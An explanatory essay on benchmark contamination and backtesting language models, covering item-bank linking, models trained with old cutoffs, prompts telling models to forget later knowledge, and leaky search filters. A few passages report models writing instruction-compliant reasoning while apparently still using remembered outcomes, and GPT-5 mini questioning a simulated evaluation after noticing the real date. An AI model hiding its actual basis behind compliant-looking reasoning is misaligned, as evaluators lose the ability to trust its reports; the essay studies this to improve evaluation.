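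Human exams have a milder version of this problem. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues, 2026) describes how Duolingo can link quarterly data from its English test, with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers each quarter. The procedure fits a provisional link between two quarters using anchors, the items they share, then removes the worst-fitting 10% of anchors and tries again, up to five times. Individual anchors don't have to keep exactly the same difficulty, as long as the anchors do in aggregate.

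The procedure works well when only a few items have leaked. But if a model trained on the whole public set, all of the anchors could become easier for it at once. No anchor would stand out, and the procedure would count the entire shift as greater ability.

Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, compared the rankings of 47 public models on the original wording of four well-known benchmarks and on paraphrases of the same items. The rank correlation was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. If all the models have memorized a benchmark to a similar extent, their scores rise together and their order stays the same. In a simulation, the ranking changed meaningfully only when leakage gave some models an advantage of about 16 points on affected items.

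This is reassuring for comparing models that have all had the chance to train on the same items. It is less reassuring for linking an old model to a new one, because the old model took the test before the items could leak into its training data and the new one may have trained on them. When Xiao and Cheng added a model they knew had trained on one benchmark's test items, it fell as many as 17 places once they switched to paraphrases. Clean models to check anchors against are also hard to find. In another collection of results, covering 12 models and 11 benchmarks, none of the models had a cutoff before the benchmark's release for 9 of the benchmarks.

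Even without leakage, anchors become less informative as models improve. In the Rasch model, the information an item gives about ability is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of solving it, so an item with a 95% chance of being solved gives about a fifth as much information as one with a 50% chance. In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) combine the two problems in a formula where an item's power to separate the best models falls as they outgrow it, and falls further with its exposure to training or deliberate optimization. They assume this form instead of estimating it from data, but it describes the problem well. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes generating new items when a model's ability is outside the range of the anchors, and using a panel of reference models to place them on the old scale, so the link again depends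 on retesting models.

### What expired items are still good for

Items that are no longer clean for newer models are still clean for the snapshot the evaluator first tested, so the old result remains a valid record of how that snapshot performed on material from that time. It can also serve as a baseline for checking whether a hosted model has changed. Kim and colleagues could tell that Claude Opus 4.7's results had changed because they reused the same citations, whereas new ones might have differed in difficulty. Even contaminated items work for this check, because memorized answers should also stay the same if neither the weights nor the surrounding software has changed.

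Old answers can reveal a change in the grader too. Many evaluators grade answers with a language model, whose developer may update it without notice. *Who Drifted* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of human-graded items. If the grader's scores on that set change, the grader must be the cause, not the model under test.

Expired items can also show that a new model is weak. Leakage normally raises scores, so a model that may have trained on last year's problems and still solves only 30% of them would probably have done no better without that training. A company that needs 80% on such problems can reject the model without waiting for clean ones, but a 90% score on the same items would not justify accepting it, because leakage may have inflated the score.

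## Training a model from scratch with an older cutoff

An evaluator could train a model with an older cutoff instead of waiting for newer test items. A model trained only on text written before 2020 could be tested on anything published since then, including items that predate the cutoffs of all current models.

In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Owain Evans proposes training models from scratch with cutoffs anywhere from 2019 back to Roman times. Evans's easiest case is a model with a 2019 cutoff that forecasts events up to 2024. Its training data would predate the pandemic, so an evaluator could give it the news of early 2020 in the order it came out and measure how well it predicted the next six months.

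Training a model from scratch with an older cutoff would end the shortage of test items. At LiveCodeBench's rate of 44 problems a month, a model with a December 2019 cutoff would have about 3,700 clean problems by December 2026, enough to measure 70% accuracy to within ±1.5 points. An evaluator could also score that model's five-year forecasts immediately, while those from a model with a June 2026 cutoff only start to resolve in mid-2031.

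Models with older cutoffs could also be used to test whether a model can make discoveries that came after its training data. Evans suggests asking a model whose data ends in 1989 to reinvent the web or quantum computing. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on data up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) cite that question in *Introducing talkie* as one motive for their model, which was trained only on text published before 1931.

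There are five common reasons for thinking that none of this is feasible:

- Every test date needs its own full training run.
- Too little old text survives to train a capable model.
- Documents carry wrong dates, so later text gets in anyway.
- Post-training brings in later knowledge, because it relies on modern people and modern models.
- The resulting model is too weak and too outdated to stand in for the one the evaluator cares about.

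The last objection is the most serious for anyone testing a current model. How serious the other four are depends heavily on how far back the cutoff is.

### What exists, and what it cost

Drinkall, Rahimikia and colleagues trained twelve small models on news and Wikipedia, with yearly cutoffs from 2011 to 2022 (*Time Machine GPT*, 2024). ChronoGPT has a version for every year from 1999 to 2024 (He, Lv and colleagues, *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, 2025). Yan, Tang and colleagues trained twelve larger models, for 2013 to 2024 (*DATEDGPT*, 2026). Two of the historical models are TypewriterLM (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, *A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) and talkie (Levine and colleagues).

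Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each parameter (weight) and each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weight:

*operations* ≈ 6 × *parameters* × *tokens*

For one DatedGPT model this gives 6 × 1.3 billion × 100 billion, or about 8 × 10²⁰.

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TimeMachineGPT (each) | 2011 to 2022 | 117 million | 2.5 billion | 2 × 10¹⁸ |
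| ChronoGPT (first version) | 1999 | 124 million | 21 billion | 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| DatedGPT (each) | 2013 to 2024 | 1.3 billion | 100 billion | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 140 billion | 6 × 10²¹ |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 2 × 10²² |

Yan and colleagues needed about 2,000 hours on an A100, an older data-center chip, for each round of training. At $2 an hour, that would be about $4,000 per model and under $50,000 for all twelve. At the same speed and price, talkie's pretraining would have cost about $100,000.

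Evans put the cost of training a leading model at more than $200 million, at a time when the newest models were from 2024. At the price above, $200 million buys about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly 2,000 times as many as talkie took and 50,000 times as many as one DatedGPT model. Newer chips perform more operations per dollar, so the real gap is probably wider. For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

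### One run can serve many dates

An evaluator who wants models with 26 different cutoffs can train only the first from scratch. He et al. trained the first ChronoGPT on text from before 2000, then continued training it on one year of text at a time through 2024, saving a version at each cutoff. Training all 26 versions took fewer tokens in total than training a single DatedGPT model.

Evans suggests a variation for larger models, in which a developer trains on everything up to 2021 and then copies the model. One copy continues on later text, while the other goes over the 2021 data again. Evans expects this to produce slightly worse models, because training text normally comes in a mixed order, but it saves most of the cost of a second run.

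The procedure can only move a model's cutoff forward in time. Drinkall and colleagues trained their 2022 model on another billion tokens of older text, a common way of adapting a model to an earlier period. They measured perplexity on the names of 310 national leaders who came to power between 2013 and 2020. Models adapted to the period two years before the leaders took office still had much lower perplexity on the names than models never trained on later text. The same was true of the word "COVID-19" for models adapted to periods before the pandemic.

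Giving GPT-6 Astra old newspapers therefore can't turn it into a model with a 2019 cutoff. A developer would have to choose the cutoffs before training and feed in the text in date order. This is inconvenient, but it takes far less training than a separate full run for each date.

### How much old text there is

There is enough text to train models with cutoffs in the last decade or so. Yan and colleagues got about 100 billion tokens for each year from FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of web pages, and stopped there to limit computing time. Their models' average benchmark scores ranged only from 39.4 for 2013 to 41.8 for 2024. Evans says the text missing for earlier years is mostly social media and casual web pages, which matter less for forecasting and science than papers, statistics and encyclopedias.

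Text from before the web is scarce. To train ChronoBERT, a companion to ChronoGPT, He and colleagues assembled only 7 billion tokens of good text from before 2000 and went over it more than 70 times. Luo and colleagues had 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Levine and colleagues think they can expand talkie's collection to well over a trillion tokens, which they expect to be enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Evans says a modern model might need 50 trillion words.

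A widely used rule of thumb calls for about 20 training tokens per parameter. By that rule, a trillion tokens suits a model with 50 billion parameters. Training it would take 3 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the compute that $200 million buys. Repeating the text would allow somewhat more training, and adding synthetic text might too. Evans would get the synthetic text from a weaker model with the same old cutoff, so that it contains no information from after that cutoff.

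Much of the old text is also in poor condition. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so a program has to read every page from a scan. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on text from conventional scanning software performed only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer image-reading models transcribe more accurately, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text, so the team could not use them.

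### Wrong dates and later additions

Yan and colleagues dated each web page by when a crawler collected it, ignoring the date on the page. A page collected in 2015 may have been written in 1998, but it can't contain news from 2016, so this dating error doesn't let text from after the cutoff into the training data. As a check, they measured the 2020 model's perplexity on company headlines from each quarter. Perplexity began to rise around the cutoff and kept rising.

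Old books have no crawl date from when they were published, so later text can get into the training data unnoticed. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* gives the example of a 1925 book whose 1960 edition has a new preface. Editors also add footnotes, and library catalogs contain errors. One model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

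Levine and colleagues built a classifier to find and remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but it missed some. When asked who was president in 1936, talkie names Franklin D. Roosevelt and lists New Deal laws, but gets some of the dates wrong. It can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Luo and colleagues measured how common such leaks are. They asked each historical model about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025, and another language model graded the answers by two standards. The lenient standard required correct information beyond what the question contained, and the strict one also required the right year.

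| Model | Events before cutoff, lenient | Before cutoff, strict | Events after cutoff, lenient | After cutoff, strict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| talkie (chat version) | 53.3% | 34.5% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| TypewriterLM (larger tuning set) | 20.3% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 5.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

These percentages understate how much later text got in, because the models also fail to recall most of what they learned from text before the cutoff. Talkie passed the lenient standard on about nine of the 1,025 later events. If it recalls leaked events as often as older ones, around 17 of the later events are in its training data. The true number could be higher, because a leaked event would appear in few documents and so be harder to recall, or lower, because each question describes the event and a model can sometimes guess the rest.

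TypewriterLM's leaks included the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other serials that the library catalog dates by their first year. Every volume of a periodical founded in 1890 therefore passed the 1913 filter, including volumes published after 1913. The researchers can fix this fault, but a larger collection will probably contain others.

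Leaks this small hardly matter for forecasting. Suppose a model's mean Brier score would be 0.200 without leaks, but it has memorized the outcomes of 2% of the questions. Even if it forecasts those perfectly, its score improves only to about 0.196.

### Post-training without later knowledge

The example conversations that usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant come from present-day people and models.

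Levine and colleagues began with old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing guides, whose regular structure made them easy to turn into instructions and responses. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers, and talkie's average rating rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The last round used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this inevitably gives talkie some modern habits, and an earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of the process "speaking in listicles".

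He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, filtered existing data instead. They kept only the examples that GPT-4.1 rated, with full confidence, as containing nothing from after 1999. The tuned versions of ChronoGPT then completed sentences about US presidents and major events. The models got 76 of 80 events right from before their cutoffs and none of the 76 from after. The 2010 version named Bill Gates as the winner of the 2020 election.

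That check could detect a large leak but not a small one. The 76 failures come from asking 26 versions of one model about the same six events. If one in a hundred later events had leaked, there would be about a 94% chance that none of those six was among them.

Yan et al. and Luo et al. used a stricter method. A modern model helps turn an old document into training examples, but a program rejects any answer containing a word that isn't in the document, apart from common function words such as "the" and "because". Training on Yan et al.'s examples raised the average score of another group's date-limited models from 40.3 to 44.0, so avoiding leaks in post-training doesn't seem to hurt performance much, at least for small models. Modern judgment can still affect which passages become examples, but this leaks much less than stating later facts would.

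It is less clear that this would work for a leading model. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its own earlier models. An equivalent with a 2019 cutoff would need text from models that also had 2019 cutoffs, and no model from that time was nearly as capable as the ones OpenAI used. Allowing only words from the source document would also exclude most of the long worked solutions that current models learn to reason from.

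### Standing in for a current model

The existing models are far too weak to show how a current one would perform. DatedGPT's versions score between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, so they do no better than guessing. TimeMachineGPT scores at chance on two tests of common sense. All twelve versions score exactly 63.46% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Drinkall and colleagues attribute this to the small number of questions, but it seems more likely that every version gave the same answer to every question.

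Talkie is better. It scores 49.8% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending to a short description. That is about the same as GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with an eighth as many parameters. Qwen3-4B, a small modern model, scores 65.9%.

Part of this gap comes from the tests. Luo and colleagues rewrote HellaSwag questions for an earlier period, so that baking cookies became baking biscuits at the hearth. TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, using the same design and amount of computing. Removing questions that made no sense in 1930 roughly halved talkie's disadvantage relative to the twin, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

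Even so, a model trained only on old text isn't necessarily the best source on its own period. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past, finds that recent reasoning models score above 90% on its knowledge and fill-in-the-gap tasks, while talkie does poorly on the gap tasks. Talkie is only modestly good at imitating the style of a given decade, but it beats GPT-4o at writing passages that might have appeared at the time.

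Only the developer of a leading model could train a proper equivalent with an older cutoff. Training one might be worthwhile once, even at Evans's price, but developers replace their models every few months. Each new model may need another equivalent, since its design and post-training can change even when the cutoff doesn't.

An older cutoff removes useful training data as well as the answers. A model whose data ends in 2019 is not trained on the programming tools, research or written explanations that have appeared since, and a current model's skill depends partly on those. If the 2019 model forecast 2023 badly, the evaluator couldn't tell how much of the gap between it and the current model came from the lack of leaked outcomes and how much from lower capability. Moving the two cutoffs closer together reduces this problem, but it also shortens the extra clean period that the older model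 was trained to provide.

The most practical version would be for a developer to train on data in date order, save a copy of the model when the data reaches one year before the final cutoff, and post-train both that copy and the final model on filtered data. This would add a year of clean test items and cost much less than training a second model. No developer of a leading model seems to have released such a pair.

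### The 1911 test

A forecasting test can tolerate a few leaks because it averages over many questions. But a test of whether a model can discover general relativity has one answer, and a single page of a later textbook could supply it. The cataloging fault that Luo and colleagues found would invalidate such a test, because it would let the 1920s volumes of a physics journal founded in 1850 into the training data.

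*The Einstein Test* (2025) proposes a similar experiment, in which a model trained on everything known before 1905 would try to come up with special relativity. It warns that the answer can also enter through the prompt, or through a "guiding hand" in training. For example, asking a model to reconsider whether two events can be simultaneous for every observer points to much of Einstein's solution. A fairer prompt would describe the puzzling behavior of light and leave the model to find what was wrong.

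*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) names Machina Mirabilis, a project by Michael Hla, as a recent attempt at Hassabis's test. Its main model, GPT-1900, has 3.29 billion parameters. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version "includes some post-1900 data", so Hla trained another from cleaner text. He then trained this version on five passes through pre-1900 physics texts, followed by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning aimed at discovery. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training strengthens the ones that score well. If the scoring rewards answers that resemble modern physics, it can guide the model toward them.

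The training data for a second model, *GPT-1905*, ends just before Einstein's 1905 papers. It covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon. Training the model took about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, the same as one DatedGPT model.

Failure by models this small would be almost no evidence that AI can't make such discoveries. GPT-1900 answers 36.7% of the easier questions on a grade-school science test correctly, where guessing gets about 25%. Both models were also trained only on English text, which gave them worse material than a German reader had in 1905, since Einstein and many of the physicists he built on wrote in German.

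Researchers disagree about what a stronger model would do. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models lack a way to invent new explanatory hypotheses when data is scarce, and uses general relativity as the main example. *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* considers either result valuable. If AI could rediscover known theories but not find new ones, the reason might be that the remaining theories are too complex or too hard to test.

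That inference holds only if the model is good enough for its failure to be surprising, and there is too little old text to make such a model likely soon. Even Levine and colleagues' trillion tokens would produce something like the original ChatGPT, which nobody would expect to derive general relativity. Success would be more informative, but only after someone had searched the training data thoroughly for leaks. For now, unsolved problems are a better test of discovery, because they can be used to test the strongest models without retraining them.

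### Where the method already works

Some questions don't require a strong model. Yan and colleagues used their models to label company news from 2014 to 2024 as good, bad or neutral for the share price, for 61,290 combinations of company and day. For each year they used the model whose cutoff was the year before, so its training data could not include what happened next. They then simulated buying shares in companies with good news and betting against those with bad news.

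The clean models achieved a Sharpe ratio of 3.20, so they can evidently interpret headlines even though they guess on academic questions. The Sharpe ratio is average return relative to how much returns vary, and higher is better. When the 2024 model labeled the headlines from every year, the ratio rose to 3.65. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a larger ordinary model, reached 3.75.

Yan and colleagues attribute the extra return to knowledge of later events. In a separate calculation, they show that the 2024 model's labels predict returns even after accounting for the clean model's labels. But that could happen without any leakage, because two models that misread different headlines predict better together than either does alone. Adding the labels of a second clean model, from two years before the headline, would show how much a second model improves predictions without leakage.

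He et al. found little sign of leakage on a similar task. ChronoBERT, trained only on earlier text, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1, which is more than 50 times larger and whose training data covered most of the later events, had a ratio of 4.90. The difference could easily be due to chance. Both studies are consistent with a small advantage from leakage.

These models are most useful when they succeed. In He and colleagues' later paper, the tuned ChronoGPT had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two ordinary models. The ordinary models are larger and had far more training data, so the gap doesn't measure leakage. But ChronoGPT still made simulated profits, so leakage can't be the only reason language models predict returns from news. He and colleagues conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the ordinary models' performance would remain without leakage. Those figures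 are rough, because Sharpe ratios are noisy, but the reasoning is sound. Researchers can also use models like ChronoGPT as controls when they estimate how much leakage has inflated another model's score.

Talkie can also be used to test whether a model can learn to program from examples, because modern programming languages did not exist in 1930. Levine and colleagues gave versions of the model a few Python functions and asked for new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. These versions did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Most of the correct answers were single lines. In one case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The program is tiny, but the model can hardly have memorized it, and a few leaked facts about Roosevelt don't affect the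 result.

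## Asking a current model to act as if it stood at an earlier date

Training a separate model for every date is expensive and usually produces weak models, so many evaluators tell a current model to act as if it were at an earlier date. They might write "today is January 1, 2023; use nothing you learned later" and then ask about an event from that summer. Later information can still reach the forecast through the model's memory (what training left in its weights) or through anything it looks up during the test. Even a perfect search filter would block only the lookups, and telling the model to forget does not keep later information out of its search results.

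### Telling a model to forget

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* tested whether nine models could follow an instruction to use only knowledge from before January 1, 2023. It used 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest training cutoff in the group, so all nine models could have learned the outcomes. The other 276 resolved after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets.

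Without the instruction, the average Brier score was about 0.13 better on the older questions. The instruction cut that gap by 48%, to about 0.07. It cut the gap by 91% on business questions but by only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because training data contains so much text about elections and wars.

The models' written reasoning rarely revealed the problem. GPT-4o checked it for references to anything after the simulated date and found none in about 98% of cases. At least one leak was easy to see. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a probability of 100% and explained that the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had already ratified. But most of the remaining gap came from answers whose reasoning showed no obvious leak.

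The three models the paper classes as reasoning models wrote the cleanest explanations but had a larger remaining gap than the other six, 0.086 against 0.064. The paper suggests that training rewards these models both for following instructions and for being right, so they learn to write compliant reasoning that ends at the answer they remember. This is possible, but the evidence is thin because the other six include OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which are also reasoning models. Stronger models may also just remember more.

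### How much of the gap is recency

Better knowledge of the period could have helped the models on the older questions even if they remembered none of the outcomes. Using one simulated date for every question is also a problem. A model that fully followed the instruction to act as if it were January 2023 would be forecasting at most about 16 months ahead on the older questions and at least two years ahead on the newer ones, so there would probably still be a gap in performance between the two sets.

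The paper's human comparison doesn't settle this. Metaculus users scored 0.232 on the older questions and 0.243 on the newer ones, which suggests that the two sets were about equally hard. But the users made those forecasts in the first two weeks after each question opened, so they always had current news.

The comparison of two models is better evidence. On questions from the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. GPT-5.1's cutoff was September 2024, while the paper gives DeepSeek's as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another. Both models answered the same questions from the same simulated date, so the gap can't be explained by how hard the questions were or how far ahead the models had to forecast. General skill can't explain it either, because DeepSeek did slightly worse than GPT-5.1 on questions from after both cutoffs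 (0.23 against 0.21).

DeepSeek also had more background knowledge of those months, so this comparison doesn't rule out recency, although the paper says it does. Performance dropped suddenly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 and 0.17 for DeepSeek. These drops are better evidence that the models remembered outcomes, because any effect of recency should fade gradually.

A backtest set in January 2023 is inflated whether the model uses outcomes or background from 2024, because a model that followed the instruction would have used neither.

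### Facts, word meanings and consequences

Prompting a model to act as if it stood at an earlier date works much better for some kinds of knowledge than for others. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B to assume an earlier cutoff and tested whether their answers changed to match.

| Kind of question | Example | Success rate |
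| --- | --- | --- |
| Facts | Who is the US president? (cutoff 2022) | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff about 2010) | 70.0% |
| Consequences of later events | When will the Tokyo Olympics take place? (cutoff 2018) | 19.2% |

The right answer to the Olympics question is 2020, the year originally planned. The question doesn't mention the pandemic, so a model has to detect that its usual answer, 2021, depends on an event after the assumed date. Most forecasting questions are like this, because an oil price or an election result depends on many events the question doesn't mention. The 19.2% is therefore the figure that matters for backtests.

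Reasoning models did much better on these questions, with success rates of about 71% for DeepSeek-R1 and 51% for OpenAI's o3. This doesn't necessarily contradict the seemingly opposite finding in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, because the tasks are different. The Olympics question had two answer options, so a model could recognize 2021 as the forbidden one and pick the other, but only because it knew what happened. Elimination doesn't work for a forecast, because someone in 2023 might reasonably have given an event a probability of 30% or 60%. The model would have to work out what it would have thought if it had known less.

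Better prompts can help models keep to an earlier date. In *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) had models restate their assigned cutoff in a sentence, then recall a few relevant facts with their years, and only then answer. On questions about consequences, this raised GPT-4o's rate of correct answers from 50.5% to 66.4%. Telling it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, possibly because the model recalled later events while reasoning. These figures are not comparable with the 19.2% above, because Asai and colleagues kept only questions that all their models answered correctly without a cutoff.

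They also built a simpler test from 900 wars, battles and other events since the 13th century. They told a model to act as if it had a cutoff at most nine years before an event, then asked whether the event had ever occurred. Llama 3.3 70B correctly answered no 72.0% of the time with the ordinary instruction and 89.5% with the two recall steps. Even with those steps, its answers still showed knowledge of about one event in ten. The 89.5% may also overstate how well the steps work, because the right answer under a cutoff was always no, and a prompt that merely made the model more likely to say no would have scored well too.

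### The same figures under two dates

Economists often rely on the same instruction when they use language models to forecast inflation and interest rates. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) test whether models follow it, without needing any post-cutoff data. They give a model the US central bank's interest rate, the inflation rate and economic growth, and ask it to forecast one of these a year ahead. One version of the prompt gives the figures their true date, such as May 15, 2005, while the other dates the same figures February 15, 2030. Both versions tell the model not to use any knowledge from after May 15, 2002. A model that follows this instruction can use only the figures and older knowledge of economics, so it should make the same forecasts under both dates.

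They ran each version 100 times and compared the two sets of forecasts using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

*D* = max over *x* of |*F*real(*x*) − *F*fake(*x*)|

If 80% of the forecasts under the real date are at or below 0.5%, but only 30% under the fake date are, then *D* is at least 0.5. Eliseev and Seleznev repeated this comparison for 80 quarters between 2005 and 2025, with three variables and three open-weight models. In all nine combinations of variable and model, the forecasts under the two dates differed by more than chance would explain, even after a strict correction for testing 80 dates.

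The figures for November 2008 were an interest rate of 1%, inflation of 3.7% and growth of 0.8%. Every model made lower forecasts under the real date than under the fake one. Kimi-K2 mentioned the stress in the financial system. DeepSeek-V3.1 often mentioned no real event and sensibly argued that weak growth was a bigger danger than inflation. When the same figures were dated 2030, it considered inflation the bigger danger. Its first explanation alone would not have revealed that the date affected its reasoning.

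This shows that the models ignored the instruction, but not that they knew what happened in 2009. Eliseev and Seleznev read samples of the answers and found hardly any direct references to events after the forecast date. Most of the forbidden knowledge was from the three years before that date, so a real forecaster in November 2008 would have had it too.

They therefore ran a second version, in which the forbidden period starts on the forecast date. All three models failed again, but this version can't separate leakage from recency, which they call context bias. In at least one clear leak, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 while forecasting from August 2008.

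A model could also fail the test because it treats 2030 as special. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates. Some of these also differed (Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month), but usually by much less than the forecasts for the real and fake dates. Passing the test would not prove that a backtest is clean, since later knowledge could affect both versions equally. But the test is easy to run, and failing it is a good reason to distrust a backtest that uses the same prompt.

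### Checking the date of each claim

Another approach is to let the model give its reasons and remove the ones that are too recent. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, built a system called TimeSPEC that does this in four steps:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter and drafts a forecast with written reasons.
2. The system splits the reasons into single claims and, where necessary, searches for the date when each became public.
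3. If any claim is too recent, the system discards it and the model searches for other evidence, which goes through the same check.
4. The model makes its final forecast from the question and the surviving claims.

To measure leakage, they estimate how much each claim moved the forecast. The influence *φᵢ* of claim *i* is its Shapley value, the average change in the prediction from adding that claim to different subsets of the others. With *ℓᵢ* equal to 1 for a claim that is too recent and 0 otherwise,

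*leakage rate* = Σ |*φᵢ*| *ℓᵢ* / Σ |*φᵢ*|

If three claims have influences of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the first is too recent, the leakage rate is 60%.

On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, Qwen3.5-35B had a leakage rate of 13.1% with date-filtered search alone and 1.8% with TimeSPEC. Its Brier score rose from 0.146 to 0.161, so the forecasts with less leakage were slightly less accurate, as one would expect.

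However, the measure counts only leaks that the model writes down, and the experiments above suggest that most leaks are not written down. The final forecast also comes from the same weights, so a model that remembers the outcome can favor whichever permitted claims point toward it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that TimeSPEC blocks leaked knowledge without removing it, but it may not fully block it either.

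Their stock market task gives good reason for doubt. Qwen3.5-35B had to rank five companies from one sector by their returns over the six months from December 1, 2019, when nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. The score is (*ρ* + 1)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation between the predicted and true rankings, so 0.5 means no skill. The model scored 0.704 with a plain instruction and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. Zhang and colleagues present the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved. But 0.613 corresponds to a correlation of 0.23, which would be remarkable for stock returns in any half-year, and even more so in that one. It seems more likely that some memory of the pandemic was still helping the model, especially as the leakage rate was 12.2% even with TimeSPEC.

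TimeSPEC barely changed the score on US Supreme Court cases (0.818 against 0.815), probably because most information that helps predict a ruling is public well before the ruling.

### When the interface supplies the real date

Evaluators who test a model through a programming interface normally control the whole prompt. However, in *You can't eval GPT5 anymore*, Andon Labs, which tests models in simulated businesses, reported that OpenAI's interface was giving GPT-5 the real date. In one run, GPT-5 mini noticed that the simulation's date was August 10, 2026 while its "system date" was September 17, 2025, and considered asking which to use. In other runs it began to question further details of the simulation. Andon Labs asked for a way to override the date. A reply, apparently from OpenAI, was sympathetic, but a later one said an override would not come soon.

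A model that knows the real date can infer that the event it is asked to predict is probably over and that the evaluator knows the result. This can be a clue, even though the date doesn't reveal the outcome. Asking the model for today's date with an otherwise empty prompt is a useful check before starting a backtest.

### Searching the past with today's search engine

Forecasters need news, so many backtests also let the model search the web for pages from before the simulated date. Search engines enforce this limit poorly. A sports website may publish a match preview and later replace it with a report of the result without changing the date. An old article can also have new comments or headlines around it. Many pages have no date, and the filter must either drop them, which removes legitimate evidence, or keep them, which lets in text written after the simulated date.

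In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) measured how much later information gets past search services' date filters. Starting in September 2026, they ran searches on four services every two days for each of 150 open questions from two prediction markets, and saved the results. After the questions had settled, they repeated some of the searches for 60 of them, with each service's filter set to the original search date. A language model that was given the outcomes then judged how many questions had results that practically stated the answer. Finally, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released before the questions opened, made forecasts from the results.

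| Search results | Questions with answer revealed, no filter | With date filter | Brier score with date filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tavily | 87% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa | 90% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper | 73% | 43% | 0.194 |

With the results that Tavily had returned before the outcome, the Brier score was 0.224, which a forecaster would get by always giving the true outcome a probability of 53%. With Exa's results, the score was 0.080, which corresponds to a probability of 72%. The model was the same in both cases and could not have remembered any of the outcomes, so the improvement came from the search results.

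Exa's filter didn't help because it removes only results that Exa has dated after the cutoff, and 61% of the filtered results had no date. The fourth service, Parallel, can only exclude pages from before a date, which is no use for a backtest. The judge also flagged 10% of questions when it examined results saved before the outcome. Some of those were false alarms, and in others the answer was already public, but such cases are far too few to explain the 60% or 92%.

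Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with questions from after their models' cutoffs. With date-filtered search, leakage rates were between 16.7% and 18.5% for all three models, although none could have learned the outcomes in training.

Even if a filter dated every page correctly, the order of the results would still leak later information, because today's search engine ranks the old pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018 and got prominent results about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the pandemic began. A search for "jan 6" limited to before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. The article may have been public at the time, but a model could guess from its high ranking that the date will matter to American politics. A plain keyword search would avoid this leak but find less.

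### Reading the results before the model does

One remedy is to check the text of each search result as well as its date. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) passes every result to a second language model, which discards anything that appears to contain later information. That model is given the result and the cutoff date but not the question, so it can't pick out evidence that favors the right answer. Each forecasting model gets only questions whose simulated date is later than its training cutoff, so it isn't asked to forget anything.

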